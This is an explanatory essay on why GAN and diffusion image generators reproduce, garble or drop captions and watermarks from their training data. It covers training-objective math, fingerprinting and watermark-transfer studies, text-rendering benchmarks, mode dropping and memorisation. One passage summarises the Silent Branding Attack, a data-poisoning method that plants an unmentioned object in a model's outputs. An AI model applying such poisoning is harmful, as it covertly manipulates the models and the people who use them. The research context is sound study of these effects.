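How common a feature is doesn't determine whether it is incidental either. Bau and colleagues could remove most people, curtains and windows from generated conference rooms by switching off 20 units for each type of object, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. They suggest that the network has learned chairs as part of what makes a conference room. Collars might be just as hard to remove from a generator trained on photographs from an animal shelter where every cat wears one. They would still be incidental content if the shelter wanted pictures of cats without collars.

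## Why the training objective rewards reproducing captions

A GAN generator that never drew lettering on cats would meet its training goal less well than one that sometimes did, even though the lettering looks like a malfunction. This follows from a general result in Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, which derives the best possible discriminator for a given generator, then the generator that does best against that discriminator.

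### The best discriminator

In their design, the discriminator outputs D(x), the probability that image x is real. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the training distribution, and g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this value as large as possible:

V = (average of ln D(x) over real images) + (average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated images)

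A perfect discriminator would output 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one, which would bring V up to its limit of zero. It can't do this if the same image could have come from either source. Such an image adds p(x) ln D(x) + g(x) ln(1 − D(x)) to V. The sum is largest where its slope with respect to D(x) is zero, which means p(x)/D(x) = g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore:

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

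The score depends only on how common an image is in the training data and how common it is in the generator's output. An image that is three times as common in the training data as in the output scores 3/4, and one equally common in both scores 1/2. A captioned cat that the generator produces too rarely therefore gets a high score for the same reason as a cat in a pose that it produces too rarely.

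### The best generator

The generator's updates push V down. Against the best discriminator, V becomes:

V = −ln 4 + 2 × JSD(p, g)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares each of them with their average, m = (p + g)/2, and adds up the differences over all possible images:

JSD(p, g) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ g ln(g/m)

*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) uses this definition. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.693 nats, if they have no image in common. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms. Some papers leave out the halves, which doubles every value.

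V is therefore lowest when g(x) = p(x) for every image, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 every time. If 5% of the training pictures have captions, 5% of the ideal generator's pictures have them too, in the same positions, with the same wording and over the same kinds of cat. By this standard, the illegible letters in NVIDIA's cat pictures were a mistake, but the presence of captions was not.

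### A collection with 5% captions

Nobody has published the real share of captioned pictures in LSUN Cat, so take an invented one, ε = 0.05. Suppose a generator reproduces the clean cats perfectly and never draws a caption. The average distribution m then contains 2.5% captioned images and 97.5% clean ones, and the calculation has two parts:

- Training data against the average: 0.05 ln(0.05/0.025) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.975) = 0.0100
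- Generated images against the average: ln(1/0.975) = 0.0253

Half of the total is 0.0176 nats, only about 2.5% of the maximum. For a small share ε of captions, this value is close to ε ln 2 / 2, so halving the number of captions in the data roughly halves the penalty for leaving them out.

The table below repeats the calculation for generators that draw captions at other rates. The calculation assumes that captioned and clean images never overlap, and that the generator reproduces each kind perfectly except for how often it appears. The last column uses a second measure, where L is the distance between captioned and clean images.

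| Share of generated cats with captions | Best discriminator's score for a captioned cat | Score for a clean cat | JSD in nats | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.487 | 0.0176 | 0.05 L |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.490 | 0.0075 | 0.04 L |
| 2.5% | 0.67 | 0.494 | 0.0022 | 0.025 L |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.514 | 0.0046 | 0.05 L |

Captioned cats score higher than clean ones when the generator draws too few captioned cats, and lower when it draws too many. Training therefore moves the generator towards the rate of captions in the data, without favouring lettering in general. The first few captions reduce the penalty most, and going from no captioned pictures to one in a hundred removes more than half of it.

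A generator might add captions to the right proportion of its images but draw a fifth leg on 20% of its cats, which never happens in the training data. The same formula gives a divergence of 0.075, more than four times the divergence from omitting every caption. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce the divergence much more by learning to draw four legs than by learning to add captions.

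The pressure to reproduce captions is weak but lasts throughout training. StyleGAN's discriminator processed 70 million real images of cats. If a hypothetical 5% of them had captions, that would be 3.5 million captioned images.

### The Wasserstein distance

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed training GANs with a different measure. If the two distributions are piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where the work for each load is its amount times the distance it travels. To turn the output of the clean-only generator into the training distribution, 5% of the earth has to move from clean images to captioned ones, and the other 95% is already in place. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.05 × L, and it is the same for a generator that draws captions on 10% of its pictures.

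L depends on how much a caption changes a picture, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the example is the same however large the caption is. Take a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 1. If the lettering changes 4% of those values by 0.5 each, the straight-line distance between the captioned picture and a clean copy is about 44. If the captioned pictures show the same mix of cats as the clean ones, L is at most 44 and the penalty at most 2.2. For a translucent stock-photo watermark that changes the same number of values by only 0.1, the penalty would be at most a fifth of that.

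The choice of measure also affects whether a generator can learn to produce captions at all. In the example's first row, the best discriminator gives 0.487 to every clean cat and 1 to every captioned cat, with no gradual rise between the two scores. A generator that draws only clean cats would gain a lot by adding a complete caption, but a slight change to one of its pictures would not improve the score. Because training works by slight changes, the penalty for leaving out captions does not guide the generator toward producing them.

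Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with two parallel lines that a generator has to bring together. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum until the lines coincide, whereas the Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily as they approach. In the cat example, the ideal Wasserstein score would rise all the way from a clean cat to its captioned version, so even a pale smear along the top edge would raise it. Progressive GAN mostly uses a later refinement of this method.

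Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed a related problem early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty and ln(1 − D(x)) hardly changes if the images improve a little. They suggested that the generator maximize ln D(x) instead, which has the same end point and gives stronger corrections at the start.

The light penalty for leaving out some kinds of image is particular to GANs. Many other generators train by maximum likelihood, which makes the training images as probable as possible under the model. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this amounts to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/g), where p is an image's probability in the data and g is its probability under the model. The divergence becomes infinite if g is zero for some kind of image that occurs in the data. A model trained this way can't ignore captions completely,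 however rare they are, while a GAN can do so with only a small penalty. This is one reason to expect mode dropping, a GAN's failure to produce some kinds of image in its training data, to affect both wanted and unwanted content.

### From the proof to real networks

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof assumes networks with unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal before each generator update. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also presents the link to the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a result for an idealized setting. In practice, nobody knows p(x) or g(x). *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the actual discriminator as an approximation, a network with a fixed number of weights trained on a finite set of real and generated images.

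A powerful enough discriminator could memorize which files in a finite dataset are real. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training the discriminator to completion on such a dataset would lead to this kind of overfitting. A generator could then fool it only by copying the files. Because the files contain the captions, captions are part of what the generator is trained to reproduce, whether it learns general patterns or copies individual pictures.

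The mathematics can't determine how close a real network gets to this target. Finding out requires an experiment in which the exact contents of the training images are known.

### A hidden code in 50,000 cats

In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues ran such an experiment on the same subjects as NVIDIA, including LSUN's cats. (This is Ning Yu, who also compared the ten copies of Progressive GAN, not the Yu who built LSUN.) They wanted to trace fake images to the model that made them by adding an invisible fingerprint to a developer's training images, so that everything the finished model produced would contain it.

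Researchers first trained two networks, one to hide a code of 100 bits, each a 0 or a 1, by making small changes across the whole picture, and the other to read the code back. They then chose one code for each dataset and hid it in every training image, including 50,000 pictures of cats at 256 × 256 pixels. They trained generators from scratch on the marked images, using the standard programs and the usual training objective. They then ran the second network on the generated images and counted how many bits matched the hidden code, compared with the roughly half that guessing would get right.

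| Generator trained on marked LSUN cats | Bits read correctly | FID without the code | FID with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 98% | 45.22 | 48.97 |
| StyleGAN | 99% | 33.45 | 34.01 |
| StyleGAN2 | 99% | 31.01 | 32.60 |

The chance of matching 98 of 100 bits by luck is below 1 in 10²⁶. The results for faces were equally good, and the lowest result in the main experiment was 93%, for Progressive GAN on bedrooms. The code also did little harm to the pictures. The largest increase in FID in the study was 3.75, for Progressive GAN on cats, and the hidden pattern became visible only when the researchers magnified the differences tenfold.

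This is direct evidence for the mechanism in the proof. The pattern does not occur on real cats, and the generators had no separate training goal of reproducing the code. The code entered training only through the real pictures shown to the discriminator. Putting the code in the training data also worked better than explicitly penalizing errors in it. A Progressive GAN trained on unmarked faces with an extra penalty for wrong bits reached 93% accuracy, but its FID rose from 14.09 to 60.28.

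Even when the decoder reads the code correctly, the generator may have produced only a rough version of the pattern, because the decoder can recover most of the code from damaged images. On faces from Progressive GAN, it still matched at least 75% of the bits after moderate blurring, or after JPEG compression at quality 50.

### The codes that did not get through

Two older ways of hiding a message, both of which alter the numbers a JPEG file uses to store an image, gave a very different result. When Ning Yu and colleagues used them to mark celebrity faces and trained StyleGAN2 on those faces, the decoders got 51% and 53% of the bits right in the generated images, no better than guessing.

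The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between deep and shallow techniques. They reason that a GAN's discriminator is a deep network that picks up common patterns in images, including faint ones, so it can pass on a fingerprint made by another deep network but not hand-designed changes to a JPEG. This explanation is plausible but rather vague, since they did not test which property of the fingerprints made the difference.

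One possible explanation is that some methods change each image differently, so a discriminator may find no common pattern even though every image contains the same message. Another is that some messages are fragile. A message in the fine detail of a JPEG may be readable only if the values are almost exact, so a generator could learn some trace of it and still fail the test. Comparing deep and hand-designed fingerprints that are equally consistent and equally resistant to damage would help separate these explanations.

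Whatever the reason, the failure shows that the theorem does not fully describe real networks. The ideal generator would reproduce the JPEG messages too, because g = p includes patterns that are hard to detect. Real networks reproduce what their discriminators can detect. White capital letters are far easier to detect than either kind of hidden code, although it is much harder to draw them correctly.

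This experiment differs from the cat example mainly in that every training picture had the fingerprint. A generator that ignored it would have had no images in common with the training data, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would have been at its maximum of 0.693, about 39 times as high as in the 5% example. The discriminator could have identified every generated picture by the missing fingerprint. The experiment is therefore a good model for compression damage, which affected all of LSUN's pictures to some degree, but a much weaker one for captions.

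### Marks on some of the pictures

Ditria and Drummond (2023), in *Hey That's Mine! Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs*, marked only part of their data, which is closer to the case of captions. They used diffusion models, which have no discriminator. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between the noise added to a picture and the network's estimate of that noise. The best estimate averages over all the training pictures that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. If faint white strokes still show through the noise, most of the likely pictures have captions. A network that always removed the strokes would make larger errors, so this objective also favours captions.

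Ditria and Drummond mixed a fixed, faint pattern into chosen images, usually at a strength of 2.5%. They trained an image generator on the full collection and then generated new images at random. One classifier sorted these images by subject, and another identified which of 128 patterns each contained. Only one of the patterns had been in the training images, so the other 127 served as a baseline for chance detections.

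They began with the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and marked every aeroplane, a tenth of the collection, with a pattern. The pattern reappeared overwhelmingly in the generated aeroplanes. It also reappeared when they marked one class of CIFAR-100, only 1% of the pictures, though not clearly when they lowered the pattern's strength to 1%. It survived random flipping, rotation and cropping of the training images. When they gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern, the marks were strongest in the classes the model drew best, which fits the idea that reproducing marks is part of matching the data well.

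In another test, the researchers added a mark to the 4.8% of celebrity portraits in which the person wears glasses, almost exactly the share in the invented caption example. They then generated 1,024 faces, and all but one of those in which a classifier detected glasses had the mark. The diffusion model had learned to associate the mark with glasses, although the two are otherwise unrelated.

But all the portraits with glasses had the mark, so the model could treat it as part of how glasses look. With captions, the cat in a captioned picture can look just like the cat in an uncaptioned one. In the test closest to that situation, Ditria and Drummond marked only a fifth of the aeroplanes, or 2% of all the pictures. They still found the mark in the generated images (p = 0.00005), but the signal was much weaker than before, and less obvious than in the CIFAR-100 test, where they marked 1% of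 the pictures. They conclude that marks work less well when many unmarked images share the same features.

Some of this weakening is expected, since a perfect copy of the training distribution would have marks on only a fifth of its aeroplanes. That probably isn't the whole explanation. The 12,800 generated images should include about 1,280 aeroplanes, so a perfect copy would have the mark on about 256 of them. Chance alone would assign any particular pattern to about 10 of them. A difference that large would have given a far smaller p-value than the reported one. The model seems to have drawn the mark less often than it occurred in the data, or too faintly for the classifier to recognize. A light penalty would be expected to have this effect, although a visible caption changes a picture much more than a 2.5% pattern does.

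Meme captions also differ from fixed patterns in that their wording and position vary. A model can evidently learn a feature that has no fixed position. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the text-to-image model SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in various places and styles, with descriptions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in all the images they generated from ordinary prompts, such as one for a campfire scene.

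### Marks that pass to a second model

If a generator copies marks from its training images, a second generator trained on its output should inherit them. Two studies from overlapping teams tested this: *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) and *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025). Both teams set their detectors to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images, so a detection rate of 1% in the table means the mark has disappeared.

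| First model | Second model | Mark found in first model's images | Mark found in second model's images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 82.5% | 82.2% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | 100% | 80.4% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% | Meintz and colleagues |
| Autoregressive | Same design | 90–97% | 29–38% | Meintz and colleagues |
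| Infinity (autoregressive) | Infinity | 100% | 99.7% | Kerner and colleagues |
| Infinity (autoregressive) | Latent diffusion | 100% | 98.9% | Kerner and colleagues |

Pixel diffusion models learn from the images themselves, while latent ones, such as Stable Diffusion, learn from versions compressed by a separate network called an autoencoder. Meintz and colleagues found that the autoencoder filtered out one kind of mark before the diffusion model could learn it, so the mark was no longer part of what the proof calls the training distribution.

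Three other kinds of mark survived the compression but disappeared in the second latent model. Meintz and colleagues attribute this to the process of adding and removing noise in the compressed version. When they fine-tuned a model on a single marked image for 800 rounds, the mark still did not transfer. One of the three, Tree-Ring, did pass from a latent model to a pixel model, which supports their view that learning in the compressed version is the obstacle.

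Kerner and colleagues showed that this obstacle depends on the mark. Their method, BitMark, slightly changes the odds of each bit as the Infinity model builds an image, so that certain short bit sequences appear more often than they would by chance. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 1,000 marked images, nearly all of its output had the mark. They attribute this to BitMark making small changes throughout the picture, in both its broad features and its fine detail, so that some of the changes survive both the compression and the noise.

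These tests have the same limitation as the cat fingerprints, because the second model was trained or fine-tuned only on the first model's marked output. They also measure whether signals designed to be invisible survive, and such signals are easy to lose. An autoencoder may discard a faint pattern, but it has to keep a band of large white letters across the top of a picture, or its reconstruction would be visibly wrong.

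## Which details are copied, garbled or left out

An ideal generator would spell as well as the people who wrote the captions in its training pictures, but StyleGAN generated cat pictures with white capital letters that didn't form words. Real generators also fall short of this ideal by leaving out some of what the training pictures contain, and occasionally by reproducing a particular picture almost exactly. Whether a detail is copied, garbled or left out depends largely on how often it recurs in the same form, but also on how hard it is to draw and on settings that developers choose.

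### Letters and words

Meme captions tend to look alike, with white capitals in a band along the top or bottom of the picture, but their wording varies far more. There are 26^10, or about 1.4 × 10^14, possible strings of ten letters. If 5% of the training pictures had captions (the made-up figure from the earlier example), Progressive GAN would have had about 5,000 captions to learn from and StyleGAN about 83,000. That is enough to learn the common look, but most exact captions would have appeared only once or a few times.

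The number of possible strings overstates the problem, because very few of them are words and memes reuse many of the same ones. A generator that had learned a few hundred common words could write plausible captions. But an unconditional GAN would have to learn those words from pixels alone, because nothing in its training indicates where a word begins or that a word in large letters is the same as one in small letters.

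Varied wording also can't explain why individual letters are malformed, because letters recur constantly. At 20 letters each, 83,000 captions would contain about 1.7 million letters, an average of 64,000 examples for each letter of the alphabet. GANs do seem able to combine symbols under easier conditions, when the symbols are large and stay in one place. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* describes a test in which a network draws three handwritten digits at once, one in each colour channel, and a classifier reads them as a number from 0 to 999. Modern GANs easily produce all 1,000 numbers, although the classifier has to assign a digit to any shape, however poor, so some of the digits may have been illegible.

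The letters on a cat picture may be only ten pixels tall in a 256-pixel image, so a two-pixel error that nobody would notice in fur can turn an E into an F or a blot. Progressive GAN also learns the overall layout first, at resolutions where a caption is only a pale band, and adds fine detail later. This fits the generated cat in Colyer's post, where the text was roughly in the right place but unrecognizable.

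Another likely cause is that a generator's picture changes gradually as its random numbers change. The generator has to draw something in between when its numbers fall between those for two different captions, much like the "ghosts" that an unlabelled generator produces between classes. The Progressive GAN team reduced the ghosts on the small CIFAR-10 images by adjusting the training objective to favour fast transitions, but it had not tried this on other datasets. Many generated captions could be mixtures, because there are thousands of different captions to mix.

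### A watermark with fixed wording

Janelle Shane found that StyleGAN misspelled the name in the Shutterstock watermark, even though the watermark repeats the same name on every picture. This suggests that varied wording isn't the only problem.

Low contrast may be one reason generators get the watermark's letters wrong. The watermark is translucent, so its letters differ only slightly from the fur or carpet beneath them, and their colour changes with the background. Errors in faint letters also add less to the generator's loss under a measure such as the Wasserstein distance.

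The letters may also have been too small. "Shutterstock" has 12 letters, so if the name ran across half the width of a 256-pixel picture, each letter would have had about ten pixels, including the gap beside it, and about five if the name ran across a quarter. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on a recent text-to-image model, describes the same loss of detail. When training starts, at 256 × 256 pixels, the developers cut pieces out of large pictures because shrinking the whole picture can remove fine content.

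The position probably varied as well. Even if an agency always prints its name in the same place, websites crop and resize pictures, and the LSUN team resized them again. The network then has to draw the same 12 letters in order at different places and sizes.

A long name is also easy to misspell even if most of the letters are good. If each letter independently has a 90% chance of being right, a 12-letter name comes out right only 28% of the time. At 99% per letter, it comes out right 89% of the time. The watermark may also have been rare in LSUN Cat, in which case getting it right would have helped the network little in training. Shane's observation can't separate these causes. An experiment could do so by printing a single word on clean cat photographs and training several networks, changing only the word's contrast, size, position or frequency.

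### Book pages and eye scans

An informal comparison by Beers (2019), in *Project Report*, supports the idea that repetition and a fixed position matter. She trained a version of Progressive GAN on scanned pages from marine-science publications, which had columns, headers, page numbers and charts. She expected thick, wavy black lines in place of text, but the network produced "words" of different lengths, made of curly pseudo-letters that looked to her like Elvish script. Black print on a white page has high contrast, so low contrast isn't necessary for garbling.

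Beers then used the same process on medical photographs of the retina. Every photograph had notes printed in exactly the same place in the bottom right corner, often with some of the same words. This time the network generated precise English words that she couldn't distinguish from the real notes. As she gradually changed its random input, the text flipped abruptly from one word to another. She suggests that realistic text becomes harder to generate as the words in the training images become more varied and appear in more positions.

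The two collections also differed in how much text each image contained, since a retinal photograph has a few words in one corner and a book page has hundreds. Her other explanation for the pseudo-letters is that she had cut the network down to only 16 filters (the pattern detectors in a layer) at the final resolution of 1024 × 1024 pixels, so that it would fit onto her graphics card. If the retinal network was equally small, its correct spelling would count against that explanation, but she doesn't give its size.

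Her result helps explain the misspelt watermark. The retinal notes and the stock-photo name both repeat, but the notes are in the same place on every picture, while the watermark appears on only some of the cat pictures and in different places.

### Mirrored training pictures

A reader of Colyer's post had a simpler explanation for the unrecognizable text, blaming Progressive GAN's mirrored training pictures. Mirroring a picture makes its text run backwards, though a cat in it still looks like a cat.

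Mirroring makes the task harder because 15 of the 26 capitals gain a second, reversed form. The other 11, such as A, M and T, look the same in a mirror. Every caption also gains a reversed version, which adds in-between states for the generator to pass through. But mirroring alone doesn't make text illegible. A generator that copied the mirrored collection perfectly would produce half its captions in normal writing and half in neat mirror writing.

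Mirroring can't be the whole cause of the unreadable lettering. Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN with mirroring on their face datasets but not on LSUN, and the lettering on its LSUN cats was still unreadable. Mirroring may also have made Progressive GAN's letters worse. Comparing the two cat networks can't rule this out, because they also differed in design, training time and number of pictures.

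Progressive GAN's generated dogs would make a closer comparison. According to the Progressive GAN paper, the dog network had the same settings as the cat network but was trained without mirrored pictures. If the dog images also contain lettering, somebody could check whether it is more legible than the lettering in the cat images. However, the dog network also had more training data, which could itself make the lettering more legible.

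### How well current models spell

Text-to-image models have become much better at spelling since the cat images were generated. The table shows results from two tests, as collected in *LLaDA-Image*, with 1 as the best possible score. CVTG-2K measures the share of words that a model renders correctly when prompted for two to five separate pieces of English text in scenes such as advertisements, posters and memes. LongText-Bench tests longer passages in English and Chinese.

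| Model | Words correct, two pieces of text | Words correct, five pieces | Long English text | Long Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [Dev] (2024) | 0.608 | 0.431 | 0.607 | 0.005 |
| Seedream 3.0 (2025) | 0.628 | 0.561 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 0.837 | 0.816 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| Z-Image (2025) | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| LLaDA-Image (2026) | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.913 |

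Even the best model in the full CVTG-2K comparison, SenseNova U1.5 Preview, gets only 88.7% of words right on average. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, calls text rendering the weakest dimension for nearly all the models it covers. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are highly prone to misspelling and omitting text in long strings, and that they easily get the strokes of Chinese characters wrong even in short strings.

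The most important difference from the cat generators is that a text-to-image model receives the wording. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN", the model doesn't have to invent a word, but it still has to learn how letters in a prompt correspond to shapes in a picture. That requires training images whose descriptions quote the visible text correctly. The LLaDA-Image team discarded descriptions that misquoted the text. In a later training stage, the team increased the share of text-heavy pictures and raised the resolution from 256 × 256 to about 1024 × 1024 pixels. These changes address the main difficulties the cat generators faced, though the benchmark scores can't show how much each one contributed.

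The Chinese results suggest that the amount of training text matters more than the script. Chinese uses thousands of characters, so a model gets fewer examples of each character than of each English letter. FLUX.1 [Dev] almost never gets long Chinese text right, but Qwen-Image and Z-Image do as well in Chinese as in English, most likely because their developers trained them on far more Chinese text.

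Recent models still make mistakes like those of older models. In one example in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite left out the word "DAILY" and turned a time into "12-8M". A developer chose this example to show a rival's weakness, so it isn't evidence of how often such errors occur.

Some apparent spelling failures have other causes. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses harder prompts, such as one for a page with 12 lines of rhyme, each ending in "-ation". In the text category, Google's Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 41.5% of the scored tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 30.4%, up from 11.4% for GPT-Image-1. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 62.2%. The image model was the same in both tests, so a good part of its difficulty must have been in working out what to write.

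Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a web page instead of generating pixels, so ordinary software drew the letters from a font. It scored 65.4%, only slightly more than GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts. The researchers excluded tasks that their automatic grader couldn't assess reliably, which can happen if the text is unrecognizable, so some of the worst lettering may have been left out instead of counted as failures.

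All these tests measure text that a prompt asks for. When a model adds a caption that the prompt didn't ask for, it has no requested wording to follow, so high scores don't show that such captions have become legible.

### Content that generators leave out

A generator can garble content such as captions, but it can also leave out a kind of content entirely, which is called mode dropping. It learns only from the scores its own images receive, and those scores don't show what is missing.

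The Progressive GAN paper acknowledges that the design does not explicitly require a generator to represent the whole training distribution. To encourage variety, the NVIDIA team gave the discriminator an extra number that measures how much the images in a batch differ from one another. The discriminator can use this number to identify a generated batch that is more uniform than a real one. This works better for broad variety than for rare content. If 5% of the training pictures had captions, 44% of real batches of 16 would contain none (0.95^16), so a generated batch of cat pictures without captions would not stand out.

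Generators can also underproduce content that isn't rare in the training images. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) describes a test of five popular GANs on collections with equal numbers of pictures in each class. The researchers trained the generators without labels, then used a classifier to count how often each class appeared in the output. All five produced some classes much more often than others, and further training didn't correct the imbalance.

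*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examines which objects GANs leave out. It compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, such as bed, curtain or person. It summarizes the differences in a single distance, calculated with the same formula as FID but using the number of pixels each class occupies instead of a classifier's features.

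For networks trained on LSUN bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older design called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling error. StyleGAN produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

These totals could not show whether the generators had left the objects out or had drawn them so badly that the labelling network failed to recognize them. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching through all of a 15-layer network proved too difficult, so they searched only the later layers:

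1. They trained a second network to estimate, from a photograph, the internal numbers that would lead the generator to draw it.
2. They adjusted those numbers step by step to bring the output as close to the photograph as possible.
3. They compared the result with the photograph to see which objects had disappeared.

The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't draw an object, the generator can't either. The method reconstructed the generator's own pictures almost perfectly, so a poor search was unlikely to explain large differences between real photographs and their reconstructions. Large human figures standing in front of the church were missing entirely from the reconstructions.

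A developer who only wants churches doesn't need the people and cars in front of them. Mode dropping can remove this unwanted content by accident, but it also removes wanted objects such as fences and wardrobes. Frequency doesn't fully explain what gets dropped. Bau and colleagues point out that their church generator left out people even though people were more common than fountains in the training pictures, and they leave the reason open. People are presumably harder to draw because they vary so much in pose and clothing.

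*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, presents the result as a general tendency of GANs to omit whole object classes instead of drawing them badly. StyleGAN's cat images fit this less well, because some of them include people, drawn very badly. Beers's book-page network had relatively few illustrations to learn from and turned them into crude ink blots. She suspects that the discriminator had also seen too few illustrations to tell good ones from bad, so it accepted the generator's poor ones.

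This may also be why captions survived but were so garbled. A few white strokes along the top edge are easy to draw and already make a picture look more like a meme. The discriminator may recognize a rough human figure as fake so easily that the generator scores better by leaving it out.

### How truncation thins out rare content

Published pictures can also lack content that the network is able to produce. This is probably true of the cats printed in the StyleGAN paper, because Karras and colleagues generated them using truncation, which pulls a picture's style numbers towards the average, with ψ = 0.7. At ψ = 0, the face network produces the same average face every time.

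A simple model shows how strongly truncation can affect rare content. In this model, a feature appears whenever a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold, and truncation multiplies the quantity's distance from the average by 0.7.

| Share of pictures with the feature, no truncation | Share with ψ = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.04% |

A feature found in half the pictures stays equally common, while one found in one in twenty drops to fewer than one in a hundred. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because StyleGAN's style numbers may not follow a normal distribution and several of them together may control whether a caption appears.

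Karras and colleagues truncated only the coarser layers. In their face network, copying the settings of the coarsest layers from one portrait to another transferred pose, general face shape and eyeglasses, while the finest layers mainly affected colours and small-scale texture. If the cat network works similarly, truncation would make captions rarer without making the remaining letters more legible.

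### Copies of training images

Repetition can also lead to memorisation, in which a model reproduces all or part of a training image. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, looked for copies in text-to-image models, starting with Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's training collection, LAION-2B, contains about two billion pictures from the web with their descriptions. Almost a third are near-duplicates of others in the collection, and about 500 million are duplicate files.

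After a single step, a diffusion model's picture is normally still a blur. Webster noticed that memorised pictures appear almost complete at that point. He took the descriptions of the two million most duplicated images and measured how much the model changed the noise in its first step:

score = ‖noise − model's output‖²

A high score suggests a memorised picture. For each of the 30,000 highest-scoring descriptions, he generated several one-step pictures from different random noise and checked whether the same edges appeared each time. He then generated full pictures for the strongest candidates and compared them with the training images.

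Some results were nearly exact copies of the training image captioned with the same description. Others matched a different training image, found by searching the collection. A third group, called "template verbatims", were copies that varied only in fixed places. Many of these came from shop pictures, such as a photograph of a furnished room that a flooring company had published with many different carpets. The model reproduced the room and changed the colour of the carpet.

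| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact copies | Copies found by searching | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Webster writes that he found no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, although his table lists four. Either way, the developers' removal of duplicates seems to have been much more effective against exact copies than against templates. Pictures of the same room with different carpets are not duplicates in the usual sense, so the filter keeps them all. They are identical apart from the carpet, so the model gets many chances to learn the rest of the room.

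These counts don't show how often the models copy images, because Webster searched where he expected to find copies. He tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only on prompts that had already looked promising for Stable Diffusion 1, and he tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney because it required manual work. An earlier study tried 350,000 prompts, also chosen from heavily duplicated pictures, and recovered only about 100 images. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

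Many heavily duplicated images showed no sign of being memorised. The images that were copied exactly were more likely than other duplicates to have repeated descriptions as well as repeated pixels. RealisticVision, a model made by training Stable Diffusion 1 further on other pictures, still produced the copies.

A meme, which puts many captions on one photograph, has much the same structure as the carpet pictures. A model trained on enough versions would probably copy the photograph closely and vary the text. The reverse is true of a watermark, where the lettering stays the same while the picture beneath it changes. Webster often saw patches of training images reappear unchanged in different places, but his method could not count them. It would also miss a logo that a model had memorised and pasted onto a new picture.

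It is less clear whether NVIDIA's cat generators memorised any whole pictures. Duplicate images in LSUN make this possible, especially for popular memes. The Progressive GAN paper shows generated celebrity faces beside the most similar training photographs, so readers can look for copies, but its LSUN appendix shows only generated samples. The same comparison for cats would show whether any of the captioned images are close copies of real memes.

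## Whether the network treats lettering as part of a cat

When Janelle Shane described StyleGAN's captioned cats on AI Weirdness, she joked that the network was "assuming that white blocky lettering is just part of what 'cat' is". Her remark could mean at least three things, which need different evidence:

- The network draws lettering on some share of its cats.
- It links lettering to cats more strongly than to other subjects.
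- It can't draw a cat without lettering.

Some of the network's cats in Shane's post have lettering, but many have none, so the network can draw a cat without it. Nobody has published how often the lettering appears.

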